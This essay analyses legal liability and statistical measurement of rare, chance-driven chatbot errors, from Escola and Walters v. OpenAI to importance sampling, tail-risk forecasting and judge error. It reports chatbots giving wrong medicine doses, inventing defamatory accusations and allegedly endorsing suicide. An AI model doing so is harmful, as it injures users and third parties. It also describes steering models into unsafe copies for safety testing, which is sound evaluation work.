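A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it "departs from its intended design" (quoted in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*), such as one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. A *design defect* is a danger in the plan itself, so every unit has it. The victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind of defect is a *failure to warn* users about a danger they could not be expected to notice.

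A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it did everything right. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most courts judge design defects by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and warning defects by asking whether the warning was reasonable. Both tests come close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

### The exploding bottle

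The best-known argument for liability without fault comes from the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a refrigerator when the fourth exploded and cut through nerves and muscles in her hand. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong, and another employee had thrown away the broken bottle. According to a later history of the case, also titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages. A jury awarded her $2,900.

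Most of the judges upheld the award under a rule of evidence called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a jury infer negligence if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the injury and such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence. An engineer from the glass company testified that it tested about one bottle in 600, at more than nine times the normal pressure, and called the tests "pretty near" infallible. The judges concluded that a careful company would have found any fault, although testing one bottle in 600 can't reveal a crack in the others.

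Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the award but wanted the court to stop requiring negligence. He argued that a maker can foresee and guard against some dangers that the public can't. An injury may ruin the victim, but the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over all its customers. Victims also know too little about the factory to answer a company's evidence that it took care. Although injuries strike haphazardly, he wrote, the danger is "a constant risk and a general one", so the protection should be constant too. California adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, in an opinion by Traynor.

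The official comments to section 2 of the Third Restatement add another reason, which is that makers choose how much to spend on quality control. A company that inspects only a sample of its bottles knows that a predictable number of flawed ones will reach customers. Its choice is therefore partly a decision about how many people will get hurt, even though chance determines which people.

A chatbot developer is in much the same position. It decides how often to test a question and whether to pay for an extra check, and it can estimate how many injuries will follow. It can also spread the cost of those injuries across its users. Fully compensating System B's victims costs an average of $5 per user. If only one query in 10,000 carried such a risk, the cost would be a twentieth of a cent per query.

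### Whether an answer is like a bottle

If each answer is a separate product, the wrong dose looks like a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended the chatbot to give the right dose and it did so in the other 99 of 100 answers. But if the product is the model, both parents used the same one with the same settings. Neither had a faulty unit, so any defect must be in the design.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that chatbot malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects, because these are generally flaws in how a maker built a particular item, not flaws in a whole product line. The way sampling works supports this view. A cracked bottle differs from its specification, but the developer's software is supposed to choose an unlikely token now and then, so it was working as specified when it picked the wrong number for the parent.

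OpenAI's accidental change to its "Extended" setting in January 2026 would fit the first category better, because users got a different system from the one the company meant to provide. But the change affected everyone who chose that setting, so any extra risk didn't depend on chance.

Lottery harm therefore has the features that led Traynor to favor strict liability, but it probably belongs to a category in which strict liability is weak. Escola would now only have to show that the bottle was flawed when it left the company, while the parent has to show that the company should have built the chatbot differently.

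A failure-to-warn claim may look easier to make, since a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't mention that answers to the same question vary. A more useful warning would say so and advise parents to check any dose against the packet. The parent would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what happened, though Ramakrishnan notes that many courts help by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning.

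### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that the phrase "intended design" in the Third Restatement would make AI developers liable for too much. An airbag's designer specifies the physical conditions under which the airbag should inflate. If it follows that specification and a passenger still gets hurt, it has not departed from its design. But AI developers usually state safety measures as results to avoid, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful answer that gets past the filter would then depart from the intended design, and the developer would be liable however carefully it built the filter.

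Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalises developers for trying to make their systems safer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, each with a 1% risk of harm, and its developer adds a filter that stops nine out of ten harmful ones. About 100 still get through. On the reading Geistfeld criticises, each of these is a malfunction of the filter, and the developer owes $50,000 if damages are $500 per injury. A developer with no filter has about 1,000 injured users, but none can claim that a filter malfunctioned.

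He proposes returning to section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, which he reads as a rule about products that malfunction in ways consumers don't expect. A court would ask whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about the product's inherent dangers. Consumers given that warning don't expect perfect safety, so one harmful answer would not prove a defect.

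Ramakrishnan's view of manufacturing defects suggests that courts might never impose the tax. If the question is how the developer built a particular unit, a filter that works as built is not a flawed unit just because it misses some harmful answers. The developer may have hoped the filter would catch every harmful answer, but that hope is not part of the specification.

A stronger objection is that expectations depend on what the company tells people. Suppose the chatbot warns every parent that one dose in 100 will be dangerously wrong. A parent who reads this expects a 1% risk, so the chatbot performs as expected even if a cheap check would have removed most of the danger. The child, who bears the risk, hasn't read the warning. The comments to the Third Restatement require a company to adopt a reasonable safer design rather than rely on a warning that leaves significant risk.

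Geistfeld could reply that a risk that is cheap to remove isn't inherent in the product, and that consumers expect makers to remove it. This would save the parent's claim, but the court would then have to compare the cost of the check with the injuries it prevents, as it does in a design-defect case.

### What a filter has to be worth

In a design case, the comparison works like the expected-harm sum, applied to one proposed change. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a year about children's medicine, and each dangerous answer does $500 of damage. The injured parent's lawyers propose a filter that checks every dose against a published table. It would cost $400,000 a year and stop 90% of the dangerous answers, but also block 2% of the safe ones, each worth $10 to users.

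| | Query risk of 1% | Query risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries without the filter | 10,000 | 100 |
| Injuries the filter prevents | 9,000 | 90 |
| Value of preventing them | $4,500,000 | $45,000 |
| Cost of the filter | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Value of safe answers blocked | $198,000 | $200,000 |
| Net gain | $3,902,000 | −$555,000 |

At a risk of 1%, the filter is clearly worth its cost, and a court could find the chatbot defective without it. At 0.01%, the filter costs far more than the harm it prevents, so the 100 injured families get nothing unless their lawyers can suggest a cheaper safeguard. The filter breaks even at a risk of about one in 750. Strict liability for manufacturing defects has no such threshold, so a company that sells one cracked bottle in a million is still liable for any injury that bottle causes.

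The result also depends on how popular the chatbot is. If a small provider received 10,000 such questions a year with the same 1% risk, the filter would prevent only 90 injuries, or $45,000 in harm. If the provider couldn't rent a cheaper filter, its design would not be defective for lacking one. Two children could then suffer the same injury from the same risk, but only the one whose parent used the popular chatbot would have a claim.

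Even when the filter was worth its cost, the parent has to show that it would probably have prevented this injury. That is easy with a filter that stops 90% of dangerous answers. Suppose instead the missing precaution was extra training that would have cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%. It would have prevented 4,000 of the 10,000 injuries and $2 million in harm. But each victim has only a 40% chance of being among those 4,000, so all 10,000 lose under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard of proof.

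Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where a negligent act had raised the chance of a certain kind of accident and that kind then happened. If a court applied this approach to the extra training, it could compensate all 10,000 victims, including the 6,000 who would have been hurt anyway. Either rule gets the total wrong because nobody can tell which victims the training would have saved.

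### Walters v. OpenAI

One of the first American judgments about a false chatbot answer came in a defamation case. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and, after several failed attempts, got an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists the three grounds, each sufficient by itself: a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

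Warnings were important to the first ground. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT might be wrong and knew from experience that it sometimes invented things. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and adds that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing one. Tedone doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight, because people may rely on chatbots more as the answers improve. A parent who has had good advice from a chatbot for a year has more reason to believe it than Riehl did.

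Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court answered that this would be strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how hard it had worked to avoid errors. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He also did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading".

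The court therefore judged the company's care rather than setting an acceptable error rate. On this reasoning, a chatbot that is wrong once in 100 answers could be lawful if nobody in the industry can do better, but a company could be negligent even if its chatbot is wrong only once in 10,000, if a simple check would have made it safer. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

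The judgment also shows how much depends on the type of claim. A publisher is not negligent merely because it knows some errors will get through, but the Third Restatement gives the same knowledge as one reason for holding a bottler liable without proof of negligence.

Randomness creates another problem in defamation, because the person harmed is usually not the one who asked. Tedone notes that answers can vary considerably between users, which makes it hard to tell how many people have read a false statement. If 10,000 people ask about a radio host and 1% of them are falsely told that he is an embezzler, about 100 people have read the claim, but he may hear from only one. In England, where a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation, he could lose if that reader didn't believe it.

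Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course between requiring full proof of negligence and making developers pay for every error. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by violating a concrete safety expectation, a jury could infer negligence from that alone, much as the jury did in Escola's case. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken care.

This inference is stronger when care makes a bigger difference to the failure rate. Suppose half of all chatbots come from careful developers and half from careless ones, and all are equally popular. If the careless developers' chatbots name a dangerous dose once in 100 answers and the careful developers' once in 10,000, about 99% of injuries come from careless developers. If even careful developers' chatbots fail 0.8% of the time, the figure is only 56%, and an injury is very weak evidence that the developer was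 careless. The proposal therefore works best for failures that a careful developer would almost never allow, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, which is one of Ramakrishnan's examples.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The product rules help the parent only if a chatbot is a product. The alternative, the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains, is to treat it as a service and ask whether the company acted reasonably. Sharkey notes that courts have long exempted professional services, such as those of doctors and architects, from strict liability.

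In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed the design of the chatbot Character.AI for her son's death. The company said it provided a service, but the federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the alleged harm came from defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The strict liability claim could therefore go ahead, though the court had not yet decided whether the design was defective (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). The court distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions in it. A parent following *Garcia* would do better to base a claim on the missing dose check than on the sentence that contained the wrong dose.

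The 2026 rulings have not settled the matter. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that harmed a young user. Epstein Becker Green describes the verdict as product liability logic applied to an algorithm. But according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court declined to extend product liability to social media, and the plaintiffs won on negligence.

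National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court began coordinating twelve suits against OpenAI in February. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or told people how to harm themselves. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a separate suit over a user's suicide proceed, but decided only that it need not wait for a similar case in state court. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

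If courts accept that chatbots are products, product liability law may also protect users on free plans. Ramakrishnan cites a passage of the Third Restatement that extends the rules to companies that give products away to promote their business.

### The new European directive

In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

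Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. A single test covers every defect, so courts don't need to distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and what its users particularly need. A chatbot promoted for family health questions would have to meet a higher standard than one sold for writing advertisements.

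Warnings matter less under the directive than they did in *Walters*. According to its preamble, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. A company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use either. It has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but that would be hard to argue about a common question, because the developer could have asked it many times and read the answers.

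The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It would not have helped Walters, whose complaint was about his reputation.

The parent faces one serious uncertainty. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object.

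An AI company could argue that a dose in a chatbot's answer is information too. The better reply is that a newspaper only carries its advice, whereas the chatbot's software produces the answer, so if the software calculates a dangerous dose, the fault is in how it works. But the Court of Justice has not decided such a case.

### Pacemakers from a risky group

The same court had already dealt with products whose danger might never appear in a particular unit. In 2015 it decided *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik*, which concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators sold in Germany. The maker had found that a seal in some pacemakers could wear out and drain the battery early, and that a switch in some defibrillators could stick. Patients had their devices replaced, and health insurers sued for the cost of the operations. Nobody had shown that the devices removed from these patients were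 faulty.

The court ruled that this was unnecessary. If devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective. Patients depend on these devices to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect a very high level of safety, and a device with an abnormal risk of failure doesn't provide it. The preamble to the new directive keeps this possibility open.

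The argument could help the parent because it makes the risk itself the defect. If tests showed that one chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers and comparable chatbots do so in 0.01%, the parent's lawyers could argue that the abnormal rate makes the chatbot defective, without finding out what went wrong in the parent's own answer. However, a court might not extend the ruling from pacemakers to chatbots, whose answers users can ignore or check. If every chatbot had the same 1% risk, the lawyers would also need another standard to show that the risk was abnormal.

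The ruling would not give the luckier parent a claim, because that parent has suffered no loss. The patients with working pacemakers had suffered a loss because they had undergone operations to remove the risk, and the court counted such operations as injuries when they were necessary.

### Proving what the chatbot answered

Under any of these rules, the parent first has to prove that the chatbot gave the wrong dose. Asking again probably won't help. If the query risk is 1%, a hundred more attempts have a 37% chance of producing no dangerous answer, so the company can't use a run of safe answers to prove that the parent is lying. The parent would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Even then, the parent would only have shown that the chatbot can make the mistake, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

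This favors the people System A injures, because a fault that appears every time is easy to demonstrate in court. System B injures just as many people, but each of them may look like someone who misread a correct answer.

A saved conversation is the obvious evidence of what the chatbot wrote. If the parent has deleted it, the company's logs may be the only record, and courts can order the company to produce them. In a California case in April 2026, a judge gave OpenAI about a week to hand a man's chat logs to lawyers for the woman who accused him of stalking her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

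A log can also settle some questions about causation. If it contains the exact answer, an expert can run the proposed filter on it and see whether the filter would have blocked that dose. The result is a yes or no instead of a 90% probability. This test doesn't work when the proposed precaution is extra training, because a retrained model would have had different probabilities and might have written something else. The company also can't reliably recreate the original answer from the question unless it uses reproducible computation and has stored the model version, the settings and the random numbers.

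The new EU directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

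This may not help if the log no longer exists. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the company has, so a developer that routinely deletes conversations after a few days may have nothing to hand over. Developers have good privacy reasons to delete conversations, but a company that expects lawsuits also has a selfish one. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating the harm they cause, and suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on those that fail to look for it or disclose it. For rare answers, that might mean requiring developers to keep a sealed copy of conversations about medicine until the deadline for an injured user to sue has passed.

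## How evaluators can measure the spread of risk

A ceiling on query risk works only if someone can measure the risk of each question. A fund that charges companies for the risks they create needs the same measurement, as does a court deciding whether one chatbot fails abnormally often. The usual safety test sends a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions, takes one answer to each, and counts the harmful answers. This gives a fair estimate of the average risk but doesn't show whether a few questions account for all of it.

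### One answer or two

Suppose a tester sends each of the 100 questions once to System A, which always fails on one of them, and once to System B, which has a 1% chance of failing on each. A gives exactly one harmful answer. B gives one on average, but 37% of the time it gives exactly one, and the two results then look the same.

A second round separates the systems. When the tester repeats the question that failed, A fails again, while B has a 99% chance of giving a safe answer. In general, the chance that two answers to a randomly chosen question are both harmful is

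E[p(x)²] = p̄² + Var[p(x)]

where p̄ is the average query risk and Var[p(x)] is the variance of the risk across questions. For A this chance is 1%, and for B it is 0.01%. One answer per question can reveal p̄ but not the variance, however many questions the tester asks.

### Splitting the variance

Count a harmful answer as 1 and a safe one as 0. The law of total variance then divides the variation among all answers into two parts:

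p̄(1 − p̄) = Var[p(x)] + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

The first term on the right is the *between-query variance*, which arises because some questions are riskier than others. The second is the *within-query variance*, the variance among people who ask the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split to test scores in general and calls the two terms "data variance" and "prediction variance".

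Systems A and B both have a total variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In A, every p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and all the variance lies between queries. In B, p(x) is the same for every query, so the first term is zero and all the variance lies within queries.

Differences between queries can come from the subject or only from the wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore separates three sources of variation: how hard the question is, how it is worded, and chance from run to run. Its main results include chance in the wording figure, so that figure is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

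Someone who only wants an average score has little reason to repeat questions. If a tester takes K answers to each of N questions, the variance of the average is

Var[p(x)] / N + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (N · K)

and a larger K shrinks only the second term. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the between-question share of the variance for several models on a programming test and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On those figures, even unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of the average by only 5 to 41%. It makes sense to spend the budget on new questions instead, and this may be part of the reason why one answer per question is so common. But it is the wrong way to spend it if the aim is to find out how unequal the risks are.

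### When chance explains almost everything

The variance split has a trap. Take a third system, C, for which half the queries have a one-in-a-million risk and the other half have a one-in-a-thousand risk. The average risk is about 0.0005, so the total variance is also about 0.0005. The between-query variance is

((0.001 − 0.000001) / 2)² ≈ 0.00000025

or about 0.05% of the total. C's developer could truthfully report that 99.95% of the variation in harm arises among people who ask the same question. Yet half of the users face a thousand times the risk that the other half face, and they suffer 99.9% of the injuries.

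This happens because a yes-or-no outcome is very noisy when harm is rare. Even in C's riskier half, 999 answers in 1,000 are safe, so knowing which half a user belongs to hardly helps predict whether that user will get hurt. The between-query share can never exceed the highest query risk, M. Since p(x)² is at most M · p(x), Var[p(x)] is at most p̄(M − p̄). Dividing by the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), shows that the share is at most (M − p̄)/(1 − p̄), which is never more than M. If no query to a chatbot is riskier than 1%, at least 99% of the variance will therefore be within queries, no matter how unfairly the chatbot spreads the risk.

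| System | Average risk | Within-query share of variance | Harm from the riskiest 1% of queries | Harm from the riskiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| C | 0.05% | 99.95% | 2% | 99.9% |

Variance alone barely distinguishes C from B, but the last column shows the difference. An evaluator who cares about equal chances therefore needs the distribution of p(x) itself, for example the risk at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of queries, and the share of all harm that the riskiest queries cause.

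### How many answers a tester needs

If a question has a risk p of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting k safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^k. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. After 300 safe answers in a row, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe answers in a row, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

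To limit the estimated risk for one question, a tester needs many answers to that same question. A tester who gets 300 clean answers to each of 100 questions has 30,000 clean answers, but they only limit the average risk across the questions to one in 10,000. One question could still have a risk of 1% if the other 99 had none.

Measuring a risk takes even more answers than ruling one out. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of harmful answers. If a tester finds ten in 10,000 answers, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Getting within 20% of the true figure takes roughly 100 harmful answers, which means collecting about a million answers if the risk is one in 10,000.

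Small samples can also make questions look different when their risks are the same. Each of System B's 100 questions has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sent. If a tester sends each question 100 times, then on average 37 questions will produce no harmful answers, 37 will produce one, 18 will produce two, and 8 will produce three or more. The tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that some questions are perfectly safe and others have three times the average risk. The simplest remedy is to send the suspicious questions again and estimate their risk from the new answers alone. For System B, those estimates would average about 1%.

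If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, 30,000 answers to one question cost $30, but the same test on a million questions would cost $30 million. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by sampling fewer answers to questions that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

### Sending 313 requests 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the larger tests of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from a published test set, such as asking for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They did not try to get round the models' safety training. Five openly available models answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, and another model, trained as a judge, scored every answer. For comparison, each model also answered each request once using the most likely token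 at every step.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one likeliest-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but Llama eventually gave a harmful answer to about 30 more requests. For most of the apparently safe requests, the first column doesn't show whether the risk is zero or several percent.

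The second column shows how many requests carry some risk but not how much. A request that failed once in 10,000 tries counts the same as one that failed half the time. The models are also small and answer without reasoning at length first, and the people sending such requests want the harmful answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would give a parent the wrong dose. They do support Jones and colleagues' earlier finding that many requests a model usually refuses still carry a small risk.

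### Borrowing failures from an unsafe copy

Sending every question 10,000 times is too slow for routine use, so Angell and colleagues used a statistical method called *importance sampling*. They studied a version of the model that fails often, then corrected the results for its higher failure rate.

Suppose a chatbot names a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. A tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. If the tester alters a copy of the model to name the same dose in one answer out of five, about 100 of the copy's 500 answers will be dangerous. The copy is 2,000 times more likely than the original to write each of them, so the tester counts each as 1/2,000 of a dangerous answer. The total is 0.05 in 500, which equals the original chatbot's rate of one in 10,000.

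In practice the correction differs from answer to answer. The estimate is

p̂(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [P(oᵢ) / Q(oᵢ)] · H(oᵢ)

where P(oᵢ) is the probability that the real model writes answer oᵢ, Q(oᵢ) is the probability that the copy writes it, and H(oᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful. Both probabilities come from multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can write every harmful answer that the real model can.

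To make the unsafe copy, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing. If the multiple is too large, the copy writes harmful answers that the real model would almost never write, and the estimate depends on a few answers with very large weights. The researchers therefore searched for the best multiple, blended the copy with the original, and could switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

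Most estimates based on 1,000 answers per request from the copy agreed with those based on 10,000 answers from the original. Across all the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked at least as well as plain repetition in tests for flattery and invented facts, which used 20 innocent but leading questions for each fault. Those questions are closer to the parents' case than requests for fraudulent emails are.

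The comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so nobody has checked the method where it would save the most work. One estimate puts the risk at about one in 200 billion, which no affordable experiment could confirm. The method also requires access to the inside of the model, so a parent's lawyer couldn't use it on ChatGPT without OpenAI's help.

Angell and colleagues then had another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about one in 8 million, but one of its rewrites had a risk of 28%. This was the worst rewrite, so it overstates the usual effect of rewording, but it shows that testing one wording may reveal little about the risk of a subject. A developer therefore has to test many versions of each important question.

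### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A popular chatbot receives many more queries than anyone can test. The riskiest query among a million real ones will probably be riskier than any in a test set of 1,000, because a larger sample is more likely to include unusual queries. Jones and colleagues found a pattern that lets a developer estimate how much riskier it will be.

The forecast uses only the top of the distribution. Let Q(n) be the query risk that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In the study's data, the logarithm of Q(n) usually shrank by about the same proportion each time n grew tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and the forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a sixth with each further tenfold increase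 in n.

| Share of queries | Risk they reach or exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 800 | Forecast |

The method takes the ten riskiest test queries, transforms each one's risk p into −log(−log p), and fits a straight line through the results. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century.

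Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they may lead a developer to release the model.

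A tenfold margin of error is wide for a court or a regulator, but a developer could still use the estimate to judge whether to expect a few failures or thousands.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the instructions. A computer can calculate this probability without sampling, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. A smaller experiment used repeated sampling, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would fail more than half the time. Angell and colleagues offer their own estimates as a better input for such forecasts.

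The forecasts also assume that real queries resemble the test queries. Someone trying to misuse a model will change tactics after a refusal, and a new group of users may ask questions that nobody tested.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose risk is above some threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

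With a threshold of 10%, the first measure would flag only System A, while the second would flag both systems. In the experiments, the second measure could be high even when no single query was very risky, which is when most of the harm is lottery harm.

### When the judge is wrong

People can't read 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, so researchers use another model to label them, and this judge makes mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models respond once to each of 400 harmful requests. The same judge then labelled these same answers 12 times, using differently worded instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 was always among the least safe, but models with similar scores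 often swapped ranks. Zhang didn't compare the labels with human ones, so it isn't clear which instructions were best.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that collecting more answers from the chatbot averages out random differences between them, but doesn't remove the error from a choice such as the scoring method, which shifts all the scores together.

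The problem is worst for rare harm. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the measured risk is

s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose the true risk is one in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. The measured risk is then about 11 in 10,000. In a test of 30,000 answers, the judge would flag about 33, of which only about 3 would be harmful. People can easily check 33 answers by hand and should do so. Finding the harmful answers that the judge missed is harder, because they are among almost 30,000 unflagged answers.

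False alarms matter for the results of Angell and colleagues too. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. Such errors probably don't explain most of their findings. The judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's answers to 82% of requests, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. But the judge might make more mistakes with another model's writing style, so the other percentages are less certain.

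A judge's errors can also distort the measured spread. If a judge always misreads one kind of answer, such as doses in unfamiliar units, some questions that aren't risky will look risky. Random mistakes will look like lottery harm.

### From test questions to real users

Test sets contain far more dangerous questions than ordinary traffic does. This is sensible when the aim is to find failures, but it can reverse the picture of where harm occurs. Suppose half of a test set consists of hard questions with a 4% risk and the other half of ordinary ones with a 0.01% risk. The average is about 2%, and almost all the harmful answers come from the hard questions. If only one real query in 1,000 is hard, the average risk in use is

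0.001 × 4% + 0.999 × 0.01% ≈ 0.014%

and ordinary questions cause about 71% of the harm.

A developer can correct for this by weighting each type of question by how often it occurs in real use. Purely random samples of real conversations would contain too few questions about rare illnesses, so it is better to test more of those and reduce their weight in the total.

Even a correctly weighted average describes queries and not people. If someone asks m questions, each with an independent risk of p, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is

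1 − (1 − p)^m

If each question carries a 1% risk of a bad answer, a user's chance of getting at least one is about 10% after 10 questions, 39% after 50, and 99% after 500. System B treats every query alike, but its heavy users face much more risk than its light ones.

A user's risk also depends on how harmful answers are spread across questions. Someone who sends the same question to System B 50 times has a 39% chance of at least one harmful answer. With System A, that person gets either 50 harmful answers or none. If the person instead sends 50 different questions out of the 100, there is a 50% chance that they include the one that System A answers harmfully. A developer therefore needs to know how many questions people ask and how often they repeat them to calculate anyone's exposure, since someone with a chronic illness, for example, may ask about the same drug every week.

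### What developers report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a description of the tests they ran on it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a harmless response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, on requests that were clearly harmful or broke the company's rules. The requests covered 16 subjects in seven languages. For this result, the model did not have the standing instructions it gets in Anthropic's own chatbot. With them, the rate was 99.53%. The company deliberately graded strictly and tested without some of the safeguards it uses in practice.

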